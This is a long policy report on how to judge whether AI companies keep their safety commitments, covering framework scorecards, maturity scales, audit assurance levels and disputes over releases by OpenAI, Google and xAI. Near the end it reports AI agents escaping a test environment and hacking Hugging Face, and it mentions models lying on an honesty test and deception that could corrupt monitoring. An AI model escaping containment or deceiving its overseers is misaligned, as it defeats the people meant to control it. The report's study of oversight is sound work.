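The main disagreement is over Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues score only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other assessments also count safety research and the reports that accompany new models. This difference can explain the overall grades, but not the grades in the frameworks domain, where the institute's reviewers judged the same kind of document and still preferred Google's.

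More likely, the two sets of graders valued different things. In the July edition, the Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers credited Google for tying its thresholds to security levels developed by RAND, a research institute. They praised Meta's account of how threats could unfold but criticised its undisclosed thresholds and its weak treatment of chemical and biological risks. SaferAI gave Meta more credit for that account and for its plans to look for new risks after release. It marked Google down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both assessments seem fair. SaferAI's scores for the two companies differ by less than one point, so it would be sensible to call them level on its scale and treat the Future of Life Institute's index as a mild reason to prefer Google.

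### Text, weights and writing for the rubric

The most obvious objection, as with the scores for the 2023 pledge, is that the scores measure what companies write rather than what they do. Both graders accept this. Stelling and colleagues add that a company with a detailed document but poor follow-through may score too high. Like Wang and colleagues, they reply that companies should document their practices publicly, so a low score still means that the framework describes inadequate risk management.

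That reply helps a regulator who wants to know what a company has bound itself to do, but not someone who wants to know whether a model's files are safe. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards, and it earned 90% for defining its security measures. xAI wrote only that it had "appropriate" standards and got zero. Neither score involved an inspection. The index goes a bit further by counting tests that companies have actually run in its risk assessment domain, but the institute concedes that it must assume the companies' reports are truthful.

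Another objection is that the graders choose the weights. SaferAI publishes its weights and scores, so anyone can try different ones. OpenAI beats nine of the other eleven companies on all four dimensions, so no reweighting could put any of those nine above it. Anthropic's first place is less secure, because OpenAI would pass it if identification and analysis counted for 30% each and the other two dimensions for 20% each.

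Nobody can run the same check on the index, because it has no fixed weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute says the lack of fixed weights lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical, but admits that this is in tension with consistency. The grades also depend on which experts are chosen. Axios pointed out that the panel includes several prominent critics of the industry's course, and Mistral told the outlet that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Mistral may be right about some indicators, but it got an F for frameworks because it promised in Seoul to publish one and has not. Meta, which has also let the public download advanced models, has written a framework.

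The most important objection for judging good faith is that companies can write their frameworks to fit the rubric. SaferAI suggests improvements to every company on every criterion, which helps honest companies but equally helps a company that wants a better score for little work. If Google added a board committee on risk, a risk committee of senior managers and yearly external audits to its framework, in wording as firm as the best now in use, its total under SaferAI's weights would rise from 20% to about 26%. That would be enough for third place, before either committee had met or any audit had begun.

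Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can earn points for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for an auditor who lacks the expertise. Their partial answer is that firm wording, which scores best, also exposes a company if it breaks a commitment. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but the exposure is still real because an employee or a regulator can find out whether a promised committee ever met.

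The two frameworks that changed during the study both lost points, so there was little sign that the companies had written them to suit the rubric. xAI's August 2025 version loosened its wording and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google's earlier version had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the pace as an example, and named three internal councils with a role in oversight. The new version removed the figure and referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified its changes. Google may have found that the old threshold was badly calibrated, and its councils may still meet, but outsiders now have fewer specifics to hold it to.

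### What a rising score would prove

If the criteria and the graders stay the same, a rising score shows that a company's commitments have become more specific or firmer. SaferAI's scores are fairly well suited to this because SaferAI keeps its method fixed. Its first round, in 2024, counted all of a company's public documents, so comparisons should start with the July 2025 round, which covered only frameworks and already used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

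The index is less steady, as some grades have changed when the framework did not. OpenAI's framework, which dates from April 2025, got a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and a C+ five months later. xAI's framework went from a D+ to a D between the last two editions, although the reviewers' evidence sheet for July 2026 still listed the August 2025 version and not the newer one xAI had issued in December. Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for having a safety team.

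No company's frameworks grade moved by more than one step between those two editions, so any single change could be noise, including Anthropic's rise from C+ to B-. In the edition that gave Anthropic the B-, reviewers objected that the company had withdrawn its promise to pause development unilaterally, and one wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A grade can evidently rise even when a company drops a central commitment, if enough else in the document improves.

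A higher score for a framework's text alone is weak evidence of good faith, for the same reason that publishing a framework is. Its likelihood ratio should be only slightly above 1. New text that contains a milestone is stronger evidence, but most of that evidence comes on the due date, when it becomes clear whether the company met the milestone.

A falling score is harder to interpret, because an honest company may weaken a promise after learning it was a bad one. Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs that give the reason for each revision, and they note that Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite at length. A regulator could ask every company for a change log.

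## Maturity scales for safety practice

A company can raise its framework score by rewriting a few sentences, so observers also need a way to record whether the company acts on them. A maturity scale grades how well established a practice is, in ordered levels from written policy to proven routine. Software buyers and American courts have used such scales for decades, with mixed results.

### Five levels for software makers

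The best-known scale came from the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) described five levels. Customers could use the levels to evaluate a supplier, and suppliers could use them to find their own weak points.

| Level | How the organisation works | What an assessor must see |
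|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Work is ad hoc, and success depends on individual effort | Nothing, since every organisation starts here |
| 2. Repeatable | Projects are disciplined enough to repeat earlier successes | Project plans, records of cost and schedule, and control over versions of the software |
| 3. Defined | Every project uses a version of one standard process | The written standard, training records and reviews of code by colleagues |
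| 4. Managed | Managers measure the process and the quality of the product | Numerical quality goals, and data showing whether projects meet them |
| 5. Optimizing | The organisation uses those measurements to keep improving | Causes of past defects, and the changes that staff made because of them |

Levels 2 to 5 of the Capability Maturity Model contain 18 "key process areas", such as project planning. According to the University of Maryland's *SEI Capability Maturity Model (CMM)*, assessors assign a level after repeatedly assessing an organisation's performance in these areas, and the organisation draws up action plans where it falls short. To reach a level, it has to satisfy every area at that level and below. This is stricter than averaging scores, which lets a company offset a zero for internal audit with high marks elsewhere.

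There is some evidence that the levels track quality. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from one large IT company. Higher maturity went with fewer defects. It also took extra effort, but the better quality more than made up for this in time and work saved. That is encouraging, although the data came from a single company and concerned ordinary software defects, which are much easier to count than catastrophic risks.

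### Albuquerque's three grades

Court-supervised police reform uses a simpler scale, and the people being graded often take part reluctantly. In 2014 the US Justice Department found that police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, had a pattern of using unconstitutional force, and the city agreed to a settlement supervised by a federal court. The settlement contained 276 paragraphs with measurable requirements (Dinelli, 2024, *Federal court hearing on 19th federal monitors report*).

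An independent monitor, James Ginger, graded the Albuquerque Police Department's compliance at three levels. According to KOB's *APD meets DOJ reform requirements, marking historic milestone*, primary compliance meant that the new policies were in place, secondary compliance meant that training matched them, and operational compliance meant that officers followed them in practice.

The policies came well before the practice. In his fifth report, in May 2017, Ginger credited the department with 93% primary compliance. In the same report, according to Courthouse News, he called senior officers' lack of scrutiny of force cases so "startling" as to be "deliberate non-compliance". The department reached 100% compliance on policy in the tenth report, according to The Durango Herald's *Albuquerque police complying with oversight policies*. Four reports later, compliance in practice was still at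 62%.

The later scores come mostly from Pete Dinelli's blog about the city's politics, including the posts *Federal monitor files 15th report on APD reform compliance* (Dinelli, 2022) and *Federal Monitor Files 16th Report On APD Compliance Levels* (Dinelli, 2022).

| Monitor's report | Policy | Training | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14th, November 2021 | 100% | 82% | 62% |
| 15th, May 2022 | 100% | 99% | 70% |
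| 16th, November 2022 | 100% | 99% | 80% |
| 18th, November 2023 | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 19th, 2024 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

An observer who looked only at policy would have learned nothing from these five reports. An average of the three grades would also have been misleading. In November 2021 it was 81%, while the department was failing more than a third of the requirements in practice.

The rise in the last column is good evidence that the police department changed, but weaker evidence that it wanted to, because the Justice Department had earlier threatened to seek a finding of contempt of court. *APD takes over police use of force cases* (Dinelli, 2024) reports that Ginger attributed a crucial part of the gains to better investigations of force, which the police department's own staff carried out under the guidance of an outside team. The staff did better once somebody showed them how, which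 suggests that inability was part of the problem, but doesn't show whether they would have improved without the threat.

The missing 4% in the last report also matters more than its size suggests. It consisted of ten of the 276 paragraphs (3.6%), all about the civilian agency that investigates complaints against the police, which lacked the staff to do its work efficiently, according to nm.news. A department could therefore score 96% while the agency meant to oversee it in future was understaffed.

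### Oakland's 23 years

Police in Oakland, California, came under federal oversight in 2003 after a lawsuit over officers known as the "Riders", whom prosecutors accused of beating people and planting evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the oversight to last a few years, but the department kept falling out of compliance amid new scandals, according to SFist's *Oakland police department may soon be free of federal oversight* (2026).

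In May 2026 the monitor found for the first time that the Oakland police department had completed all 51 required reforms. By September the department was out of compliance again because it had not finished 85% of its investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. The police chief told the judge that many of the late cases were complex shootings by officers. Some civil rights groups asked for at least another year of oversight, but the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose ending it, and the judge ended it on 29 September, according to AP's *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026).

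The judge's decision is defensible, because the department had missed one of 51 requirements and a court can't supervise a police force forever. But Oakland's record shows why a single good result shouldn't settle the matter. An assessor would have found full compliance in May but not in September. A top grade should require several good results in a row, each achieved without outside prompting.

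Oakland also suggests that time alone may not reveal whether an organisation is stalling. After 23 years of monitoring, far more intrusive than anything an AI company faces, the record still fits several explanations. The department may have found the work hard, its leaders may have lost interest whenever the pressure eased, and successive chiefs and mayors may have differed in how much they cared. The grades show when compliance lapsed, but an investigator still has to find out why.

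### A maturity model for AI risk management

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends practices but has no scale for grading how far a company has adopted them. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) provides one. Its questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics, all about actions that someone could verify, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems," rather than claims such as "our systems are secure." The assessor scores each statement and lists the evidence for it, but skips statements that don't yet apply, such as those about monitoring an unreleased product.

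Dotan and colleagues wanted to expose the gap between general commitments and daily work. They cite earlier research that found 76% of large companies reported some public sign of interest in AI ethics in 2022, such as making a commitment or hiring specialists, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% kept a log of incidents. Dotan and colleagues worry that patchy implementation can become a "misleading veneer" over harmful practices.

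They also question an assumption in many maturity scales, including some written by large technology companies, that policy comes before practice. Small companies often start with practice. One start-up told them it feared that its lack of written policies would hide the work it was already doing. This is a good reason to grade policy and practice separately, as Ginger did, and to let a company get credit for one before it finishes the other.

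The model is limited as a test of good faith because it is mainly meant to help companies assess themselves, and a company that is stalling can rate itself generously. It also covers AI harms in general, without giving special weight to the severe risks that safety frameworks address. Dotan and colleagues tried it with start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, but left proper case studies for later.

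### Four levels of external audit

External audits differ so much in depth that an auditor's verdict also needs grading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. A company could therefore get a very bad report from an audit at a very high level. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

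| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
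| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, decision and incident records, staff from several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
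| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and considered AAL-4 infeasible. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to check the estimates, though it hardly affects the reasoning behind the levels.

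The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for judging good faith. An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements at face value, and so assumes what a regulator wants to find out. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's own tests. A stalling company is more likely to skip tests or leave a policy unused than to attempt an elaborate fraud, which it seldom needs, and an AAL-2 auditor has a fair chance of noticing.

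The milestone example from the start of the report can show how much this is worth. There, 70% of honest companies and 20% of stalling ones met the milestone, and another 40% of stalling companies falsely claimed to have met it. If an auditor catches a share *d* of false claims, the probability that a stalling company passes is:

0.20 + 0.40 × (1 − *d*)

Suppose an AAL-1 audit catches a quarter of the false claims. A stalling company then passes half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4, and a pass raises the chance of good faith from 50% to 58%, compared with 54% without an audit. If an AAL-2 audit catches three quarters, the ratio is 2.3 and the chance rises to 70%. Nobody has measured these catch rates, but a shallow audit is probably only slightly better evidence than a company's unaudited claim.

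Even a deep audit of one model can mislead if it is used to judge the whole company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might find the public chatbot well protected while the company runs an internal model with fewer safeguards. The company may also change its filters or connect new tools a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

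### The case for independent verification in Britain

Outside checks still depend heavily on the companies' consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) said that safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee praises the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but the institute is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so there is no guarantee that it will see a new model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or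 that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe.

That last point goes further than the usual call for more audits. A company that has promised only to be audited can publish a report of a serious fault and carry on. The committee treats verification as one of several measures, alongside a legal right of access to models, evidence of safety before release, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. It also wants better protection for whistleblowers, who may know about records that a company has kept from its auditor. It thinks a government answerable to Parliament should decide how much risk to accept.

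The counter-argument is that voluntary cooperation has given the institute access and expertise that a more adversarial body might lose, and the committee wants to protect that cooperation. But a company acting in good faith would have little reason to stop cooperating merely because a law required what the company already did. On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the report's principles.

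California has gone further in law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, describes the state's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so the legal power to verify claims is not enough without people who can do the work.

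### Grading a promise of external audit

Suppose an AI company promises that an external auditor will check every year whether it follows its safety framework. A regulator could grade the promise at three levels, looking for resources where Ginger looked for training, because a company can write a rule without giving anyone the means to carry it out.

| Level | Evidence that earns the grade | Evidence that does not |
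|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule approved by the board that sets how often audits happen, what they cover and who receives the report | A blog post welcoming outside scrutiny |
| Resources | A signed contract with a start date, a reporting date and a list of records the auditor may see, and a named manager who must answer requests | The auditor's name in a press release |
| Practice | The auditor's own report, the log of requests and replies, and a later check that the company fixed the faults | A summary of the findings written by the company |

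If the regulator first visits in January, the company earns the policy grade because the board has approved the rule. It earns a partial grade for resources because the contract covers only the company's main public model and leaves out its security records. Practice gets no grade yet because the report is due in September. Recording a zero would confuse work that is not yet due with work the company has failed to do.

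The report arrives in September. According to the log, the auditor asked for 40 sets of records and received 28, and ten of the missing twelve concerned security. The company has now let an auditor in and carried out part of its promise. The regulator knows what to ask for next and can set a date for the other twelve. If the company hands them over in October, the gap was probably administrative. If it gives a new reason for delay each month, it is more likely to be stalling.

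Paying for an audit is little evidence of a company's intentions, since a million dollars is a small sum for a leading AI company. Giving auditors access to records is better evidence, because they may find problems. The White House accord requires six companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, which would bring them to the resources level of this scale at most. Given what happened in Oakland, companies should not get full credit for practice until a second annual audit.

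An outsider could check much less of this than a regulator. The contract and the log are likely to stay confidential, and some of the security records should be kept confidential too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board and, in some cases, regulators get the full report while the public gets a redacted one. The public version should at least state the audit's level, its scope and whether the auditor received everything requested.

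### Paperwork, gaming and new dangers

Critics complain that maturity scales reward paperwork. Albuquerque scored 93% for policy during what the monitor called deliberate non-compliance, which is good evidence for the complaint. It is also the best reply, because the separate grade for practice showed the gap between policy and practice. The complaint is fair against any scale that merges the grades into one number or lets a company prove practice with its own documents. To assess practice, an assessor has to watch the work, rerun a test or talk to the people who did it.

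Gaming is harder to prevent. Once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure, which is known as Goodhart's law. Oakland's 180-day limit could tempt a police department to close difficult investigations early, and the production metrics that aviation regulators use can create similar temptations. An AI company that knows which records an auditor will examine can keep those in order and neglect the rest.

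Random sampling makes skipped safety tests much easier to detect. Suppose a company skipped a required test for 10% of the many changes it made to its models in a year. An auditor who checks 10 changes at random will find at least one skipped test with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Checking 20 raises that to 88%. If the company chooses the sample, the probability may be zero. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria and to run tests where the company can't watch, so that it can't train a model to pass them.

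The most serious weakness of maturity scales for AI is that sampling doesn't reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for. A company could run the same well-documented tests on every model, earn top marks for consistency and still miss a new ability in its latest model. Even at AAL-3, the auditor may miss a flaw in the methods used to make models behave as intended if the rest of the industry has missed it too.

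In Albuquerque, too, scores stayed high despite serious failures. In the report that gave the department 94% for practice, the monitor also found "a grave and substantial malfeasance" by its leaders, who had wrongly ruled a fatal shooting justified, according to the Albuquerque Journal. It was the second such case in a year. Because hundreds of requirements count equally, one terrible decision can barely change the total. The monitor described the failure in his written findings, but a regulator who read only the percentages would have missed it.

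The fifth level of the software model offers a partial remedy because it requires an organisation to trace its failures and change its process in response. A regulator could ask an AI company which tests it has added in the past six months, what incident or near miss prompted each one, and which old tests it has dropped because models now pass them too easily. A company with a mature process should be able to answer within days. If its tests have not changed while its models have become much more capable, a high maturity grade should not reassure anyone about the next model.

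## Model releases checked against the companies' own rules

Grading a company's practice takes months and inside access, but on the day a company releases a model, an outsider can compare the rule in its framework with the test results it reports and the safeguards it says it has added. This cruder check can show that the company broke its own rule if the rule is precise and the results are public. It cannot show that the results are accurate, that the safeguards work or that the rule was good.

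The Midas Project, which scored the Seoul signatories, routinely checks model releases against the companies' own rules. Its Watchtower dashboard lists changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's case against three releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because the group is making the accusations, its interpretation of a rule needs as much scrutiny as the company's.

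### California's SB 53

These comparisons became legally relevant in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the act requires major AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophes, meaning events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also prohibits the companies from making misleading statements about their compliance. The state attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

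The ban on misleading statements has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company must meet both conditions, so the exception does not cover a careless statement that the company sincerely believed or a plausible one that it knew to be false.

The exception covers only what a company says. A company that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread a rule has still failed to follow it, although a court might set a lower penalty.

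SB 53 largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires very little. A company can adopt any plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law.

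This design has a reasonable defence. Dean Ball, a policy analyst cited by Gallagher, argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Ziosi and colleagues add in a Carnegie Endowment report that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. New York and Illinois have since followed California's approach. If the point is to learn, an early dispute over a badly worded rule is useful, provided someone then fixes the wording.

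### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one rule

The first prominent dispute arose about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. With that rating, OpenAI accepted that the model might make serious cyberattacks easier, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale.

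As Nolan describes the framework, a High rating for cybersecurity calls for special safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. A misaligned model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. These safeguards are separate from measures to stop criminals from misusing the model. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

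OpenAI answered that the group had misread the rule. According to the safety report it published with the model, the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report.

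The two interpretations agree about most models.

| Model | Midas Project's interpretation | OpenAI's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Below High for cybersecurity | This rule requires nothing | This rule requires nothing |
| High, and known to have long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High, and known to lack long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | No safeguards required |
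| High, with autonomy uncertain | Safeguards required | Depends on who has to prove what |

The wording favours the Midas Project. The rule requires safeguards when a model is rated High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's interpretation adds a second condition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed, and wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release".

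OpenAI's best argument is that the framework's drafters may well have had autonomous models in mind, because safeguards against a model acting on its own matter less if the model can't do much on its own. But they could have written that down. Courts usually resolve such doubts about a contract against whoever drafted it, because the drafter had the chance to be clear. SB 53 doesn't require courts to treat frameworks like contracts, but the reasoning fits well here because OpenAI wrote the rule, rated the model and decided whether the rule applied.

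Even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, its position has a further weakness, because the company told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. That puts GPT-5.3-Codex in the last row of the table. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

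Some made-up numbers show how much doubt a proxy test can leave. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of long-range autonomy before testing. The proxy misses 30% of models that have it and correctly clears 95% of those that don't. After a clear result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

A 24% chance is a weak basis for leaving out a safeguard. A cautious company would have treated "uncertain" as "yes" until it had a better test, or at least written down in advance how much doubt it would accept.

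The safety report is mixed evidence about OpenAI's honesty. Gallagher notes that its introduction says OpenAI is "activating associated safeguards", while on page 29 OpenAI acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would get the wrong impression, but a company trying to hide a violation would probably have left out that acknowledgement.

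Under SB 53, that page might help OpenAI argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith, but it would not help against the charge that the company failed to follow its framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Deep Think and the older model's tests

Google's case concerns whether a company can rely on tests of an earlier model. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

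The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

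If so, users had access to a new frontier model for a week while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations. That is an inference from the timing, and Google may have an innocent explanation. But Google's first answer is inadequate because the promise depends on whether performance has risen, regardless of whether the underlying model has a new name.

The 53-point increase in the score is less decisive than it looks. Deep Think uses more computation on each problem than the standard model, so a comparison with the previous Deep Think would be fairer. Skill at abstract puzzles is also not a dangerous ability. Still, calling the increase immaterial without rerunning the safety tests would be odd.

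Google says it ran more tests. If it ran them before the launch, it may have kept its promise, since the quoted promise was only to evaluate, and the Midas Project had asked about publication. An outsider can't tell, because Google didn't give the group a date or a result. A regulator that can demand documents, as the European Union now can, could settle most of this by asking when Google ran the additional tests and on which model.

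### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's rule left much less room for argument. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, the honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. That is almost 22 percentage points over the limit.

xAI defended the release with its unwritten exception for coding models. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act as agents, which coding models often do. One can disagree with her about that and still conclude that xAI broke its rule, since the rule concerned a score and the score was too high.

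The timing suggests carelessness more than deliberate evasion. The model came out a week after the framework, so it must have been nearly finished when xAI published the framework, and a company planning to evade the limit could have written in an exception. Perhaps the people who wrote the framework hardly talked to the people who released the model. That would be less dishonest than a deliberate breach, but it would also mean that the framework had no influence on the release.

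xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. This may mean that the company had started to take its rule seriously and worked on the model until it passed. It may also have tuned the model to the test. One result so close to the line can't show which, and a regulator would want to see how the model does on honesty questions that xAI had not seen.

SB 53 was not yet in force in August 2025, so xAI broke a public promise but not this law. A similar release now could lead to a penalty.

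### Telling an honest dispute from evasion

In all three cases, the company explained why its rule did not require more. How much such an explanation counts in a company's favour depends mostly on when the company gave it and what else it disclosed.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Google, Deep Think | xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company gave its interpretation | In the safety report that came with the release | After the release, in reply to questions | After it had the test result |
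| Fit with the rule's wording | Weak, though the purpose of the rule gives it some support | Weak, because the rule depends on performance | None, because the rule had no exception for coding models |
| What would help to settle the matter | An older OpenAI document that uses the same interpretation | A dated evaluation of the updated mode | Nothing more is needed to establish the breach |

The best test of good faith is whether the company published its interpretation before it knew that it would benefit. If OpenAI had written in 2025 that the safeguards applied only when both conditions were met, critics could have called the rule weak but could not have accused the company of inventing an excuse. Internal records from that time would be nearly as strong evidence, if an auditor or a regulator could see them.

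Failing to clarify an ambiguous rule before a release is weaker evidence of bad faith than clarifying it is of good faith, because honest people often don't notice that a sentence is unclear until they have to apply it. Suppose 40% of honest companies with an ambiguous rule clarify it before a release, compared with 5% of evasive ones. If the chance of good faith starts at 50%, an early clarification raises it to 89% (a likelihood ratio of 8), while the lack of one lowers it only to 39% (a ratio of 0.60 / 0.95).

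A company that sincerely finds its rule ambiguous can accept the stricter meaning for now, then rewrite the rule before the next release and explain the change. If it keeps the ambiguous text and resolves every doubt in its own favour, it becomes hard to believe that the confusion was honest. An observer should also check whether the company's explanations stay the same. Google's two answers to the Midas Project are compatible, but it's strange that a company with fresh evaluations of a model would first defend itself with the old ones.

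By these standards xAI has the clearest breach. OpenAI has a poor interpretation, which it at least disclosed. Google's case is unresolved.

Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such arguments before a model ships. She contrasts this with accounting in the United States, where a non-profit board of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the standards, so companies do not write the rules for their own audits. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would define the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them.

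That would take years to build. As an easier first step, companies could send a proposed interpretation to a regulator or an auditor before a release and publish the reply. An honest company would lose little except some time, while one that expects its interpretation to be rejected has a reason not to ask.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tested its models, not over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

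The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes much the same comparison as the Midas Project, but with information from an official investigation. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring, but that it failed to follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, it is strong evidence that the monitoring did not work as promised, regardless of anyone's intent.

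The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to give details of the rest and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

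The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 is narrower. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. OpenAI had a separate duty to follow its published framework, and the state's statement does not settle whether it did.

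The Unfair Competition Law is also easier to use against a company that pleads good faith. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To decide whether a statement was fraudulent under this law, California courts ask whether it was likely to deceive the public, not whether the company meant it to. Bonta may therefore win without showing what OpenAI's managers believed, and a victory on that basis would be little evidence of whether they were sincere.

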